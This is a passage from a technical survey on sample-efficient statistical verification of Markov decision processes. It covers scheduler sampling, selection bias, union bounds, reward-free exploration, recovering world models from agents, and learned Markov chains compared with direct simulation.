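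The stated confidence covers only the schedulers that the method sampled. Their highest failure probability cannot exceed the true maximum, but it can be far below it. In the rooms example, a random scheduler takes the dangerous action in about half the rooms. If all rooms are equally likely, the failure probability averages 0.5 across random schedulers, with a standard deviation of 0.0005. Even the worst of a billion random schedulers would fail with probability of only about 0.503, while the true maximum is 1.

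Scheduler sampling can therefore refute a safety claim but not prove it. If a sampled scheduler clearly exceeds the permitted failure probability, the claim is false, and the developer can study that scheduler as a counterexample. If none does, the maximum failure probability may still be above the limit. According to *Learning Algorithms for Verification of Markov Decision Processes* (2024), the same limitation applies to Uppaal Stratego, a tool that first constructs a good scheduler and then simulates it. Both approaches give only a lower bound on the maximum, and how close that bound is depends heavily on the model.

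When schedulers are sampled to find a minimum probability, the lowest value found is an upper bound on the true minimum. *Monotonic Safety for Scalable and Data-Efficient Probabilistic Safety Analysis* (2021) states that this value never falls below the true minimum and eventually reaches it as the number of schedulers grows. This holds if each sampled scheduler's probability is computed exactly, but estimates from a limited number of runs can fall slightly below the minimum. D'Argenio and colleagues estimated the minimum probability that six tourists would meet within 20 steps, in a model with about 5 × 10¹⁶ states, and got 0.496 where the true value is 0.5. This took a few tens of seconds on 64 processor cores. On a model of a self-stabilising algorithm, their estimates missed the true values by more than the stated error. Meggendorfer and colleagues note that the method gets close to the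 optimum only if good schedulers are common, and users generally don't know whether they are.

### Checking the chosen policy with fresh runs

Once a policy is fixed, it can be certified with new runs, however it was found. Again, 738 runs are enough for an error of 0.05. This guarantee doesn't depend on how many policies were searched or how good the learned model is. An unreliable planner may produce a bad policy, but the new runs will measure how bad it is.

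The runs used to choose the policy do not give this guarantee. Suppose a developer tests 1,000 controllers with 738 runs each, and all of them have a true failure probability of 0.05. A typical controller fails about 37 times, but the luckiest one fails only about 19 times. If the developer selects that controller and estimates its failure probability from the same runs, the estimate is about 0.026, and the 95% Clopper–Pearson interval, from about 0.016 to 0.040, excludes the true value. In 738 new runs, the same controller would again fail about 37 times on average.

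D'Argenio and colleagues' results contain a bias of this kind. In their model of a virus spreading through a network, the estimated maximum probabilities were between 0.0001 too low and 0.0083 too high, and the estimated minimums were between 0.0070 too low and 0.0001 too high. These errors were within the permitted 0.01, but nearly all of the range was in the direction in which selection biases the estimates.

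A developer can reuse the original runs if the guarantee covers every candidate from the beginning. With 1,000 controllers, this takes 2,120 runs for each one instead of 738, or about 1.4 million additional runs in total. Testing only the winner with fresh data takes 738 additional runs. When a planner computes a policy from a learned model, the candidates are all the policies the planner could have returned, so Yin and colleagues use uniform evaluation when no new runs are possible. A developer with a large log can also set part of it aside for the final check, but if another policy produced the log, the check depends on how well the log covers the new policy's behaviour.

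If the controller fails the check and the developer uses the results to improve it, the next version needs new runs because the old ones helped shape it. Testing more versions also raises the chance that one passes by luck. A developer who plans to test up to ten versions and release the first one that passes can allow each test a tenth of δ, which raises the number of runs per version from 738 to 1,199.

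## Answering many properties from one data set

A run shows whether the robot fell, how long the trip took, how often the robot waited and which rooms it passed through. A tester who records whole runs can therefore score the same data against many properties.

### Many properties of one policy

Suppose a tester lists K properties before collecting any data and then scores every run against all of them. By Hoeffding's inequality, each estimate is off by ε or more with probability at most 2 exp(−2nε²). The probability that at least one of them is off is at most the sum of these K probabilities, which is called the union bound. All K estimates are therefore within ε, with probability at least 1 − δ, once

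n ≥ ln(2K/δ) / (2ε²).

For 1,000 properties with ε = δ = 0.05, this gives 2,120 runs. Collecting a separate 738 runs for each property would take 738,000 runs and give a weaker guarantee, because each estimate would have its own chance, up to 5%, of being off by more than ε. On average, up to 50 of the 1,000 estimates could be wrong. With shared runs, doubling the number of properties adds only 139 runs.

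The union bound holds even though all the estimates come from the same runs, but it requires more runs than necessary when properties are closely related. For example, "falls within 100 steps" and "falls within 101 steps" nearly always have the same answer. The Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality covers "falls within t steps" for every t at once with only 738 runs, so the tester can pick the time limit after the runs are done.

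For rare failures, the number of runs needed also grows logarithmically with the number of kinds of failure. Showing that one kind has a probability below one in a million takes three million runs without it. Showing this for 1,000 kinds at once takes about 9.9 million, or ln(K/δ)/p, where K is the number of kinds, p is the probability bound and δ is the allowed chance of error, here 0.05. If no failure of any kind occurs, three million runs are still enough, because "some failure occurs" is a single property.

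### Properties suggested by the data

The union bound no longer applies if the tester looks at the data before choosing a property. Suppose each run records the final positions of 999 switches, and each switch independently ends up on or off with equal probability. With 2,120 runs, the estimated probabilities of "on" are very likely all within 0.05 of ½. The tester then notes which position was more common for each switch and adds the property that more than half of the switches end up in their more common position in a run.

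A fresh run has the new property with probability exactly ½. In the recorded runs, each switch is in its more common position about 50.9% of the time, and over 999 switches this slight excess raises the share of runs with the new property to about 71%. The estimate is therefore off by 0.21, four times the permitted error.

There are 2^999 ways to pick one position for each switch, and the data determined which of them the tester asked about. Covering all these properties takes about 139,000 runs. The K in the formula therefore has to count every property the tester might have chosen if the data had turned out differently.

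Testers can limit that number by seeing only "pass" or "fail" after each test and choosing the next property from those results. Ten tests in a row can then involve at most 1,023 different properties across all possible results, which takes 2,124 runs. A thousand such tests take about 139,000 runs, because the requirement grows in proportion to the number of tests instead of its logarithm. Using fresh runs for each of the thousand tests would take far more, about 2.1 million in total. For a single property suggested by the data, the simplest remedy is to test it on 738 fresh runs.

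### A different best policy for each property

A safety claim about all controllers requires finding the worst controller for each property, and these controllers differ. The one most likely to fall down the stairs is probably not the one most likely to drain the battery. With a generative model, this hardly increases the amount of data needed, because the plug-in method can plan for K known rewards with only about ln K times as much data as for one.

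Answering many properties from one data set is harder if the learner can only run the system from its start. A learner pursuing one reward mostly visits states that matter for that reward, so its data may contain almost nothing about states that matter for another. Reward-agnostic exploration avoids this by collecting the data before the learner knows any reward. The learner then receives K rewards, chosen independently of the data, and has to find a near-optimal policy for each.

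Zhang, Ma and Singla (2020), in *Task-agnostic Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, do this with a standard learning algorithm whose rewards are all set to zero. The algorithm adds a bonus to every state-action pair, proportional to 1/√t after t visits, so it favors pairs it has rarely tried. The true value of every state is zero, so any value the algorithm assigns measures the remaining uncertainty. They prove that the error for each of the K real rewards is at most this value. On the order of SAH⁵/ε² runs of H steps are enough for all K rewards, with K adding only a ln K term to the logarithmic factors. Learning the K policies separately would take K times as much data as learning one.

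Zhang and colleagues also prove that the bound must depend on K if the learner only observes samples of each reward. Their proof assumes that the learner already knows the transition probabilities, so the only difficulty is estimating K unknown reward functions. In verification, the properties are usually known, so there are no rewards to estimate. They leave open whether the logarithm is necessary in that case.

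Li, Yan and colleagues (2023), in *Minimax-Optimal Reward-Agnostic Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, reduce the factor H⁵ to H³, which is the best possible even for a single reward known from the start. Let μ(s, a, h) be the probability that the exploring learner takes action a in state s at step h. Their method estimates how often different policies visit each state-action pair, then looks for the mixture of policies that maximises the sum of ln μ over all pairs and steps. This sum is very low if the mixture neglects any reachable pair.

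At the maximum, shifting a little weight towards some other policy π cannot increase the sum. Writing μ^π for that policy's visiting probabilities, this means that Σ (μ^π − μ)/μ ≤ 0. The sum has SAH terms, so

Σ μ^π(s, a, h) / μ(s, a, h) ≤ SAH

for every policy π. No policy can therefore depend heavily on pairs that the learner rarely explores. Once the rewards arrive, the planner also subtracts a penalty from the value of each action, which is larger for actions with few samples.

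### The cost of finding an exploration policy

The improved rate applies only when ε is small enough, because finding a good exploration policy also takes data. Ridel and Cohen reduced this requirement to S²AH⁴/ε runs. Their learner needs about SH² visits to every pair that it can reach with a probability of at least roughly ε/(SAH²), and dividing the number of visits by this probability gives the number of runs. This number is called a low-order term because it grows only like 1/ε, so the main term SAH³/ε² exceeds it once ε is small enough.

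In practice, the low-order term dominates, because it is SHε times the main term and so is larger whenever ε exceeds 1/(SH). In the running example with H = 10, that threshold is one ten-millionth on a scale from 0 to 10. Even with only 20 states, the low-order term is 100 times the main term at ε = 0.5. The table below gives the guarantees for the running example at ε = 0.5, using the bounds that Ridel and Cohen list, without constants and logarithms.

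| Guarantee | Main term | Runs | Low-order term | Runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limited set of rewards, Zhang and colleagues | SAH⁵/ε² | 4 × 10¹² | none listed | |
| Limited set of rewards, Li and colleagues | SAH³/ε² | 4 × 10¹⁰ | S⁴A⁴H⁶/ε | 2 × 10³⁴ |
| Limited set of rewards, Ridel and Cohen | SAH³/ε² | 4 × 10¹⁰ | S²AH⁴/ε | 2 × 10¹⁷ |
| Any reward, Ménard and colleagues (2021) | S²AH³/ε² | 4 × 10¹⁶ | none listed | |

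At this accuracy, the oldest method for a limited set of rewards has the best guarantee, although its main term is a hundred times larger than its successors' main terms. Ridel and Cohen's bound is five times larger than the bound for arbitrary rewards, and it becomes better than Zhang and colleagues' bound only when ε is below H/S, which is 0.00001 here. These are all upper bounds, and the best known lower bound for a limited set of rewards is only SAH³/ε². The low-order term may therefore come from the methods and their proofs rather than from the problem.

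### Covering every reward

Reward-free exploration does not require the rewards to be independent of the data. The guarantee of Jin and colleagues covers any number of rewards, including those designed after studying the data and earlier results. For every policy and every reward, the learned value is also within ε of the true value. An engineer can therefore plan for high reward and then compute the resulting policy's failure probability from the same model, which the planner's guarantee for a single reward did not cover.

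For each state and step, the learner sets an artificial reward of 1 for being in that state at that step and uses an existing learning algorithm to find policies that earn it. It then gathers its data by running policies picked at random from all those found. It does not need good data on states that no policy reaches with probability above ε/(2SH²), which is 2.5 × 10⁻⁹ in the running example.

Answering many properties from one data set requires more data by a factor of S. In the earlier example with permanent states, a reward chosen to match the errors in a learned row made those errors visible. Jin and colleagues use the same idea to prove that the factor is unavoidable. They start with a single state whose actions lead to 2n permanent states with nearly equal probabilities.

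The proof uses a list of possible rows whose length grows exponentially with n. The rows differ enough that a learner with nearly optimal actions for every reward could identify the true one. Identifying it takes an amount of information proportional to n, but the rows are so close to uniform that each sample provides only about ε² units of information. The learner therefore needs on the order of n/ε² samples for each action.

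Jin and colleagues then place n copies of this state at the ends of a binary tree. An extra reward in one copy forces every good policy to go there, and since that reward could be in any copy, the learner has to learn them all. This gives a bound of S²A/ε². Letting the permanent states give their reward at every remaining step adds a factor of H², because an error of ε/H in a probability then causes a loss of about ε.

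Ridel and Cohen get the extra factor of H, for transition probabilities that change over time, by letting the learner wait at the start. Each departure time leads to a tree with different probabilities. The reward is set so that leaving at any time other than one particular step lowers the total reward by at least 1. The learner has to know the rows for on the order of H departure times, which raises the lower bound to S²AH³/ε² runs.

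The construction needs exponentially many rewards. For K rewards fixed in advance, the extra data needed grows only as ln K, which reaches S only when K = e^S, or e^1,000,000 in the running example. So the factor of S almost always comes from letting the data influence the choice of reward.

The same distinction appears with logged data. Yin and Wang's method requires on the order of H² ln K/(d_m ε²) logged runs for K rewards fixed in advance and H²S/(d_m ε²) for arbitrary rewards, where d_m is again the rarest pair's share of the log. When the log covers all pairs evenly, these are the familiar SA and S²A rates. If the rarest pair is a thousand times rarer than that, both requirements are a thousand times larger. In the running example, a low-order term keeps the saving from fixing rewards in advance far below a factor of S, as in their result for near-optimal policies.

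### When one learned model pays off

Suppose someone has a generative model and wants to check M given policies against K properties fixed in advance. Let ε̄ again be the permitted error as a share of the range. Counting H steps per run, direct simulation takes MH ln(2KM/δ)/(2ε̄²) transitions, because each policy's runs can serve all K properties. A model accurate for every question takes on the order of S²AH/ε̄². The horizon and the error appear in the same way on both sides, so they cancel, and the two routes cost the same when

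M ln(2KM/δ) / 2 = S²A.

For 1,000 properties in the running example, this happens at about 500 billion policies. The number of properties has little effect because it appears only inside the logarithm. The table gives the corresponding results for other tasks, in the running example and in a small system with 20 states and 5 actions.

| Task | Data without sharing | Shared data | Break-even, 20 states | Break-even, a million states |
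|---|---|---|---|---|
| K properties fixed in advance, one policy | K | ln K | K = 2 | K = 2 |
| K properties fixed in advance, best policy for each | K · SA | SA ln K | K = 2 | K = 2 |
| 1,000 properties fixed in advance, M given policies | M ln M | S²A | M ≈ 250 | M ≈ 5 × 10¹¹ |
| K properties, each chosen after seeing the last result, one policy | K ln K | S² | K ≈ 100 | K ≈ 7 × 10¹⁰ |
| K properties, each chosen after seeing the last result, best policy for each | K · SA | S²A | K ≈ 20 | K ≈ 10⁶ |

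In the third row, "without sharing" means separate runs for each policy. In the last two rows, it means fresh data for each property. The formulas for models leave out a constant, so the larger break-even points are only order-of-magnitude estimates.

The last row is the most relevant to an engineer who repeatedly adjusts a reward and replans. Once the number of reward versions exceeds the number of states, one reward-free data set requires less data than collecting a fresh set for each version. An engineer will quickly pass that point in a system with 20 states, but almost never in one with a million.

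Learning the whole model is more worthwhile when each state has few successors. If every state-action pair in the running example has only ten possible successors, S²A becomes SAΓ with Γ = 10. The break-even for given policies then drops from 500 billion to about 8 million. For repeatedly adjusted rewards, it drops from a million versions to about ten, up to logarithms.

The error ε matters again when the learner can only run the system from its start. Finding the best policy separately for each of K fixed rewards takes about K · SAH³/ε² runs. Ridel and Cohen's bound implies that a shared data set needs fewer runs only when K exceeds about SHε, which is five million in the running example. With Zhang and colleagues' bound, the threshold is about H², or 100 in the same example.

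### Recovering the model from a capable agent

An accurate transition model is enough for planning towards any goal. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove in *General agents contain world models* that, conversely, if an agent does well enough at sufficiently many goals, its choices reveal the transition probabilities.

A goal in the theorem is either a sequence of subgoals, such as reaching one state and then another, or a choice between several such sequences. Its depth is the number of subgoals in the longest sequence. For every goal of depth at most n, the agent's probability of success must be at least (1 − ρ) times the highest achievable probability.

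To illustrate the recovery, suppose someone carries the robot back to the corridor after every trip. The agent controlling the robot must use its first action to commit to one of two bets about the next 100 times it uses "fast": the robot falls at most k times, or more than k times. The agent can always return to the corridor and try again, so for a given k, only the fall probability of 0.1 determines which bet is better. The "at most" bet wins with probability 0.45 for k = 9 and 0.58 for k = 10. An optimal agent therefore switches from "more than" to "at most" between 9 and 10, and someone who sees only its choices can conclude that the fall probability is about 0.1.

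An imperfect agent may choose the worse bet when the two are close. For every transition probability P, Richens and colleagues show that the error of the estimate is at most

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − ρ)) ).

Each try uses two subgoals and the initial choice adds one, so 100 tries correspond to n = 201. With P = 0.1 and ρ = 0.1, the bound is about 0.03. This equals the standard deviation of a frequency observed over 100 tries, divided by √(1 − ρ). So you can learn about as much about a transition from the agent's choices as from watching the transition 100 times.

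The theorem's conclusion is weak for short goals in large systems. Summed over a row with a million equally likely successors, the bound guarantees an L1 error of at most 0.11 only when the goals have more than 160 million subgoals. For shorter goals, the theorem allows the agent to have a much cruder model, and at depth 1 the agent may have no model at all. Richens and colleagues construct an agent that is optimal for all goals about the next state, whatever the transition probabilities are, so those probabilities cannot be inferred from its choices.

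The theorem also requires that the system be finite with fixed transition probabilities, that the agent see the full state and act without randomness, and that every state be reachable from every other. The last condition excludes any system with permanent failures, such as a robot that stays at the bottom of the stairwell. The goals also have no deadline. If they did, an agent could ignore states it can hardly ever reach in time, as the reward-free learner does.

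*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes some of these conditions. Agents that randomise still reveal the transition probabilities if ρ is below ½. For agents that don't randomise, choices between just two sequences are enough, and the error shrinks like ln n/n instead of 1/√n. For example, the agent might bet either that the next "fast" trip ends in a fall or that the next m trips all end safely. If the fall probability is 0.1, an optimal agent switches from the second bet to the first when m rises from 21 to 22, which places the probability between 0.0996 and 0.1027.

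The result for agents that see only part of the state is less informative than it sounds, because the goals still refer to the hidden states. An agent can therefore reach a goal without being able to tell that it has. Cifuentes notes that if the goals refer only to what the agent observes, the agent can be optimal without knowing the underlying system.

The theorem makes the demanding assumption that an agent is competent at every goal. Richens and colleagues tested what happens without it by training agents on random runs of a system with 20 states and 5 actions. All the agents failed completely at some goals, so the theorem gave no useful bound. Still, the average error of the recovered model fell like 1/√n, where n was the greatest depth at which the agents' average shortfall stayed within 4%. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (2026) proves a version of the theorem that requires only good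 average performance over a set of test goals.

Estimating the transition table from a trained agent's choices takes no new data from the system. Training an agent that meets the theorem's conditions must therefore take at least as much data as learning the table to the accuracy recoverable from those choices. The theorem implies that the agent's policy determines a transition model, but not that the agent plans with it.

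Richens and colleagues suggest extracting models from capable agents to help check that those agents are safe. But the error bound depends on ρ, the agent's shortfall from the best achievable success rate, and that best rate depends on the transition probabilities the tester is trying to find.

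## Learned Markov chains compared with direct simulation

These break-even points come from worst-case formulas, and many real systems are easier to learn than the worst case. In experiments, learning a chain has required anywhere from no more data than simulation to over a thousand times as much, depending on which questions the chain is used to answer.

### The same estimate from the same runs

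Bazille, Genest and colleagues (2020), in *Global PAC Bounds for Learning Discrete Time Markov Chains*, proved that direct simulation and a learned Markov chain give exactly the same estimate of a time-to-failure property, the probability that a system fails before it returns to its starting state. Both methods use the same set of complete runs, each of which ends in a failure or a safe return. Direct simulation estimates the failure probability as the share of runs that failed. The other method divides the number of times each transition occurred by the number of departures from its state, then computes the failure probability from the resulting chain.

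The reason is that in complete runs, a departure follows every arrival in an intermediate state. Let n be the number of runs, n_s the number of departures from state s, and n_rs the number of moves from r to s. For every intermediate state s,

n_s / n = Σ (n_r / n) · (n_rs / n_r),

where the sum runs over all states r. The fraction n_rs / n_r is the learned transition probability, so this is also the equation for the expected number of visits to s in one run of the learned chain. The equations for all states have only one solution. The learned chain therefore visits each state, and moves from it into failure, exactly as often on average as the recorded runs did. (The proof in the paper is different. It rearranges the recorded runs without changing the transition frequencies.)

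Learning the chain therefore takes no extra runs, and any valid interval for the share of failed runs also holds for the learned chain's answer. This is true even if the system isn't a Markov chain, because the argument uses only counts.

Other estimates from the same chain lack this protection. Suppose a robot reaches a staircase through room A on 50 recorded trips and through room B on another 50, with nine falls after room A and one after room B. The learned chain gives the correct overall share of falls, 0.10. For "passes through room A and falls" it gives 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05, while the share in the recorded trips is 0.09. If the route doesn't affect falls, 0.05 is the better estimate because it uses the data from both routes, and direct simulation would need nearly twice as many trips to be equally accurate. If the route does affect falls, the learned chain's estimate stays wrong however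 many trips the tester adds.

### How a tiny error can change the answer

Bazille and colleagues illustrate the risk of using a learned chain for other questions with a three-state example. From s₁, the system moves to s₂ with probability τ and to s₃ with probability τ, and otherwise stays where it is. It never leaves s₂ or s₃. The probability of reaching s₂ is ½, whatever the value of τ. Now suppose the learned chain has τ − η/2 for s₂ and τ + η/2 for s₃. Its L1 error is η, and the computed probability of reaching s₂ is

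(τ − η/2) / (2τ) = ½ − η/(4τ).

If τ is one millionth and η is 1.98 millionths, every learned transition probability is within one millionth of its true value, but the computed probability is 0.005 instead of 0.5. Such errors are realistic, because a million observations of s₁ contain only one move to s₂ on average. With probability 37% they contain none, and s₂ then looks unreachable from the observed frequencies.

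If the learner knows the transition graph, Laplace smoothing prevents this last mistake by adding a small number to the count of every possible transition, but it does not make the estimated ratio between the two small probabilities accurate. To estimate that ratio accurately, the learner has to know how small τ can be or observe enough departures from s₁. *Certifying Almost-Sure Reachability in Unknown MDPs* (2026) shows that certifying that an unknown MDP reaches its target with probability 1 also requires such extra knowledge, as in the earlier coin example.

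### The conditioning number

Bazille and colleagues use a quantity they call conditioning to measure how much a chain can magnify transition errors. For a given target, a state is undecided if the system may either reach or miss the target from it. ℓ is the smallest number of steps within which the system has a positive probability of leaving the undecided states from every one of them. The conditioning number C is the smallest probability, over all undecided starting states, of leaving within ℓ steps.

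Suppose the true and the learned chain have the same transition graph, and every row has an L1 error of at most η. Let E be the largest difference between their probabilities of reaching the target. Over ℓ steps, errors in the transition probabilities contribute at most ℓη. With probability at least C, the run has by then left the undecided states, and later errors no longer affect the outcome. So E ≤ ℓη + (1 − C)E, which gives

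E ≤ ℓη / C.

This is the same kind of recursion as in the simulation lemma, with C in place of 1 − γ.

In the three-state chain, ℓ is 1 and C is 2τ, so the bound is η/(2τ), twice the actual error. For the robot's slow policy, C is 0.2. The estimates 0.02, 0.18 and 0.80 have an L1 error of 0.02, so the bound is 0.1, while the actual error is 0.05. The argument also holds with the true and learned chains swapped, so the learner can compute C from the learned chain.

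### All CTL formulas, but not all LTL formulas

Verification researchers often write properties in linear temporal logic (LTL) or computation tree logic (CTL). An LTL formula describes what happens along a run and can be arbitrarily long. Bazille and colleagues prove that no finite sample is enough to learn a chain that is accurate for all LTL formulas, because a single wrong transition probability makes the chain inaccurate for some formula.

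Suppose a coin shows heads with probability 0.5 and the learned chain has 0.501. The probability that more than 50.05% of the first ten million tosses are heads is below 0.1% for the real coin and above 99.9% in the learned chain. More data would shrink the error, but a formula about more tosses could still have very different probabilities in the two chains. Limiting the number of steps removes the problem, because if every row has an L1 error of at most η, the probability of any event within H steps changes by at most Hη/2.

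A CTL formula describes which paths exist from a state, such as "some path leads to the dock". Whether a state satisfies it depends only on the transition graph, which Bazille and colleagues assume the learner knows. They consider the probability that a run reaches states satisfying one CTL formula while passing only through states satisfying another. However complicated the formulas are, each one picks out a set of states, so every such property is the probability of reaching one set through another. A finite system has finitely many pairs of sets, so one chain can be accurate for all these properties.

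This would no longer work if the formulas could contain probability thresholds. If the fall probability from some state is exactly 0.05, the state satisfies "the fall probability is at least 0.05", but it does not in a learned chain where this probability is 0.0499.

The learning algorithm runs the system until a state repeats, then resets it and updates the learned chain. It stops when every state has enough observations. The number required grows in proportion to (ℓ/C)² for the worst target. For the robot's slow policy, with an error of 0.1 and 95% confidence, this stopping rule requires about 4,400 steps from the corridor. Estimating only the fall probability takes about 380 steps under the same kind of rule.

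### What the experiments measured

Bazille and colleagues counted observed transitions on five small systems, with ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05. They averaged the figures over 100 repetitions, except that they learned System 4 for all CTL formulas only once because it took so long.

| System | States | Transitions | Observations for one property | Observations for all CTL formulas | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
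| 1 | 3 | 4 | 191 | 1,463 | 7.7 |
| 2 | 3 | 7 | 991 | 4,159 | 4.2 |
| 3 | 30 | 900 | 2,753 | 8,404 | 3.1 |
| 4 | 64 | 204 | 1,386 | 1,872,863 | 1,351 |
| 5 | 200 | 40,000 | 18,335 | 79,823 | 4.4 |

The paper's text gives a range of 4.3 to 7 for the ratio outside System 4, but the counts in its table give 3.1 to 7.7.

System 4 models nine components that break and get repaired. The nine are hardly ever all broken at once, but some CTL formulas concern what happens after that, so the learner needs data with many visits to this state. Estimating the probability of reaching the state requires no visits to it, since its absence from the data already shows that it is rare.

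In Systems 3 and 5, any state can follow any other with equal probability, as in a small version of the running example. In theory, the ratio should grow with the number of states, but it barely changes, partly because the runs get longer. The failure probability is ½ in both systems, and estimating it took about 183 runs in each. But a run averages 15 steps in System 3 and 100 in System 5, so the number of observations still grew with the number of states.

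The other part is a gap in the proof. The stopping rule limits the error of each transition probability, but the error bound requires a limit on the sum of the errors across a row (the L1 error). System 5 had about 400 observations per state, and each row has 200 equally likely successors. The L1 error of a typical row is therefore about 0.55, far more than the 0.1 assumed in the proof. With an error that large, the learned chain's probability that the next state lies in some set can be wrong by more than 0.25. By the earlier bound for learning a row, reaching an L1 error of 0.1 in all 200 rows takes about 6.6 million observations, 360 times as many as certifying the single property. The gap matters much less in Systems 1 and 2, where a state has at most three successors.

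Another test compared the learned chain's failure probability with the true one, 1,000 times each on Systems 1 and 2. The error was below 0.1 in 999 repetitions on System 1 and 995 on System 2, while the guarantee requires 950 for each. This test could not have revealed the gap, because it checked one property chosen in advance on systems with short rows.

The stopping rule is also in some doubt. Bazille and colleagues attribute it to an algorithm by Jianhua Chen, but Meggendorfer and colleagues could not find the formula in Chen's work, and they point out that Chen's analysis does not cover probabilities close to ½. This doubt does not affect the equality between the learned chain's answer and the simulation estimate, and a tester can combine that equality with the Clopper–Pearson interval instead of the stopping rule.

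### Chains with a quadrillion states

For very large models, Bazille and colleagues considered only one property per model, with ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.001. The largest model, of a contract-signing protocol, has about 1.7 quadrillion states. Its property has probability ½, so estimating it takes about 38,000 runs, averaging 1,200 steps each. These runs can visit at most 46 million states, or about one in 37 million. Two other protocols need only 506 runs, the Massart bound for a probability of 0 or 1.

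An earlier method that only tests whether a probability exceeds a threshold needed 219 runs for those two protocols and about 1,000 for smaller versions of the contract-signing protocol. It ran out of time on the largest version because it also analyses which states can still reach the target.

These results give little evidence of how good the learned chains are. The prototype could not simulate models of this size, so the model checker PRISM generated the runs, and the table reports the number of runs that the formulas require. Estimating the property by simulation takes exactly the same number of runs. Learning also produces a partial chain, but the guarantee covers only the property chosen beforehand.

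### Equal time instead of equal accuracy

In all these comparisons, the learner observes the system's state directly. Wang, Sun and colleagues (2016), in *Should We Learn Probabilistic Models for Model Checking?*, studied learners that receive only a sequence of observations and must infer the states. They gave the learners and direct simulation the same time, from 30 seconds to 30 minutes, and compared the answers with the exact ones.

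The first learner, AALERGIA, arranges the recorded sequences in a tree whose nodes each stand for one history. It merges two nodes into one state if their last observation is the same and the data show no clear difference between their futures. A parameter controls how readily it merges nodes. AALERGIA chooses this parameter using a score that is higher for a better fit to the data and lower for extra states. Its search works only if the score has a single peak, but Wang and colleagues found that the score can rise and fall repeatedly. They therefore wrote a genetic algorithm that searches directly for the best way to assign nodes to states. It mutates and recombines good assignments, and allows one more state after each round until the score stops improving.

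The test systems were standard PRISM benchmarks and randomly generated chains. The genetic algorithm was usually more accurate than AALERGIA, but simulation was significantly more accurate than both. Learning worked well for small systems, such as random chains with eight states, but on some larger ones, the learned models produced results far from the true values.

This design favours simulation when runs are fast, because the learners spend much of their time computing. In another of the paper's experiments, the genetic algorithm took about an hour to learn a network with 1,024 states from 20,000 observations, and a simulator could generate far more observations in that time. A comparison with equal data would be more relevant for a physical system with slow or expensive runs, but Wang and colleagues did not make one.

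With equal data, merging states leaves some answers unchanged. The counting argument for complete runs still holds when several histories share one state, as long as the learner keeps failures and safe endings separate. The computed probability of failure then equals the share of runs that failed.

Learned chains can, however, be inaccurate for properties with a time limit. Suppose a lift ride always takes three steps, and the only observation at each step is "in the lift". If the learner merges the three histories into one state, the learned chain leaves the lift with probability ⅓ per step. It then gives probabilities of 0.33, 0.56 and 0.70 that the ride is over within one, two and three steps, while the true values are 0, 0 and 1. Wang and colleagues observed the same pattern in a leader-election protocol. The true probability of electing a leader within L rounds jumps as L increases.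 Simulation gave the right values, but the learned model's estimates changed smoothly and were far off for L = 3, 4 and 5.

Neither approach worked on a file-transfer protocol that very rarely fails. None of the recorded runs contained a failure, so the learned models gave a failure probability of 0. For a fairness property of the contract-signing protocol, the learners had to track dozens of variables and took days or longer. Learning took seconds after the researchers simplified the observations by hand, but finding a simplification that preserves the answer is difficult in general.

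Learning has a clearer advantage when nobody can restart the system. Wang and colleagues used one long recording from each of several simulated gene networks and from a water-treatment plant. For the gene networks, they report very small mean squared errors in the long-run state probabilities. In the network with 1,024 states, the error after 20,000 observations was 4.7 × 10⁻⁸, which corresponds to a typical error of about a fifth of the average probability of 0.001.

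The learned models of the water plant covered three of its roughly 50 sensors and were tested on 7,000 readings from another day. On average, they assigned the new readings a probability of 0.97 to 0.99. The readings change slowly, so a model that nearly always predicts no change would also do well, and the test gives little information about rare faults.

### Learning only the part that matters

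A learner interested in one property, such as the maximum failure probability of an MDP, can often leave out most of the transition table. Meggendorfer and colleagues use the transition graph to decide which probabilities the learner has to estimate:

- A search of the graph finds the states whose value is 0 or 1 whatever the exact probabilities are. The learner can skip their rows.
- The learner can merge the groups of equal-valued states described earlier, along with any state from which an action leads into such a group with certainty.
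- If only one transition leads into a state, the learner can combine it with the next step and estimate how often the system takes both. This saves one probability.

The last idea extends to larger fragments of the system. The learner can record only where runs enter and leave a fragment, instead of learning all the transitions inside it. The robot's corridor has five transition probabilities, two for "fast" and three for "slow", but treating it as a fragment leaves only two unknown numbers, the fall probability under each action.

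For a fragment with several states, the learner needs up to one probability for every combination of an entry, an exit and a choice of actions inside. If the whole system is a Markov chain, there is only one choice of actions, and treating everything as one fragment turns the method into direct simulation. With ten actions in each of a million states, there are 10^1,000,000 choices, and learning the individual transitions takes far less work. Fragments also waste data if runs spend a long time inside them, because all those steps count as one observation. Meggendorfer and colleagues tried larger groups of mutually reachable states as fragments, but none reduced the number of samples.

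To measure the savings, they first calculated how many samples would be enough in the worst case for 26 model-property combinations. The baseline was the usual method, which divides δ equally among all transitions and applies Hoeffding's inequality to each. All their improvements together reduced the number of samples by a factor of 1.6 to 1,579. The average factor was 91, or 31 without the largest value, but the median was only about 5.

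These factors include better confidence intervals and other savings that do not depend on the property. Those savings alone reduced the number of samples by factors of 1.2 to 3.1. After dividing them out, knowing the property reduced the number of samples by a median factor of just under 3. In two of the 26 cases, it saved nothing because every transition mattered. In the best case, a Pac-Man model with 557 transitions, it reduced the number of samples by a factor of about 620.

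In a second experiment, Meggendorfer and colleagues used actual runs with random actions. They computed an interval for the property with the baseline method, then looked for the smallest part of the data that gave an equally narrow interval with the improved method.

| Model | Width of interval | Runs, baseline | Runs, improved | Factor | Worst-case factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| consensus | 0.34 | 5,520 | 754 | 7 | 2.2 |
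| csma | 0.11 | 9,240 | 637 | 15 | 56 |
| firewire_dl | 0.08 | 56,160 | 24,732 | 2 | 101 |
| mer | 0.56 | 77,400 | 41,662 | 2 | 5.1 |
| pacman | 0.17 | 1,560 | 99 | 16 | 122 |
| wlan | 0.72 | 79,680 | 5,859 | 14 | 3.9 |
| wlan_dl | 0.91 | 2,483,520 | 179,046 | 14 | 5.1 |
| zeroconf | 0.07 | 8,880 | 112 | 79 | 3.0 |
| zeroconf_dl | 0.04 | 61,140 | 455 | 134 | 47 |

The worst-case factor poorly predicts the actual savings because the worst-case count assumes that the learner can sample any state directly and that each row contains a probability close to ½. In the wlan model, most rows have 16 equally likely successors, each with probability 1/16, and the better intervals save more at probabilities this small.

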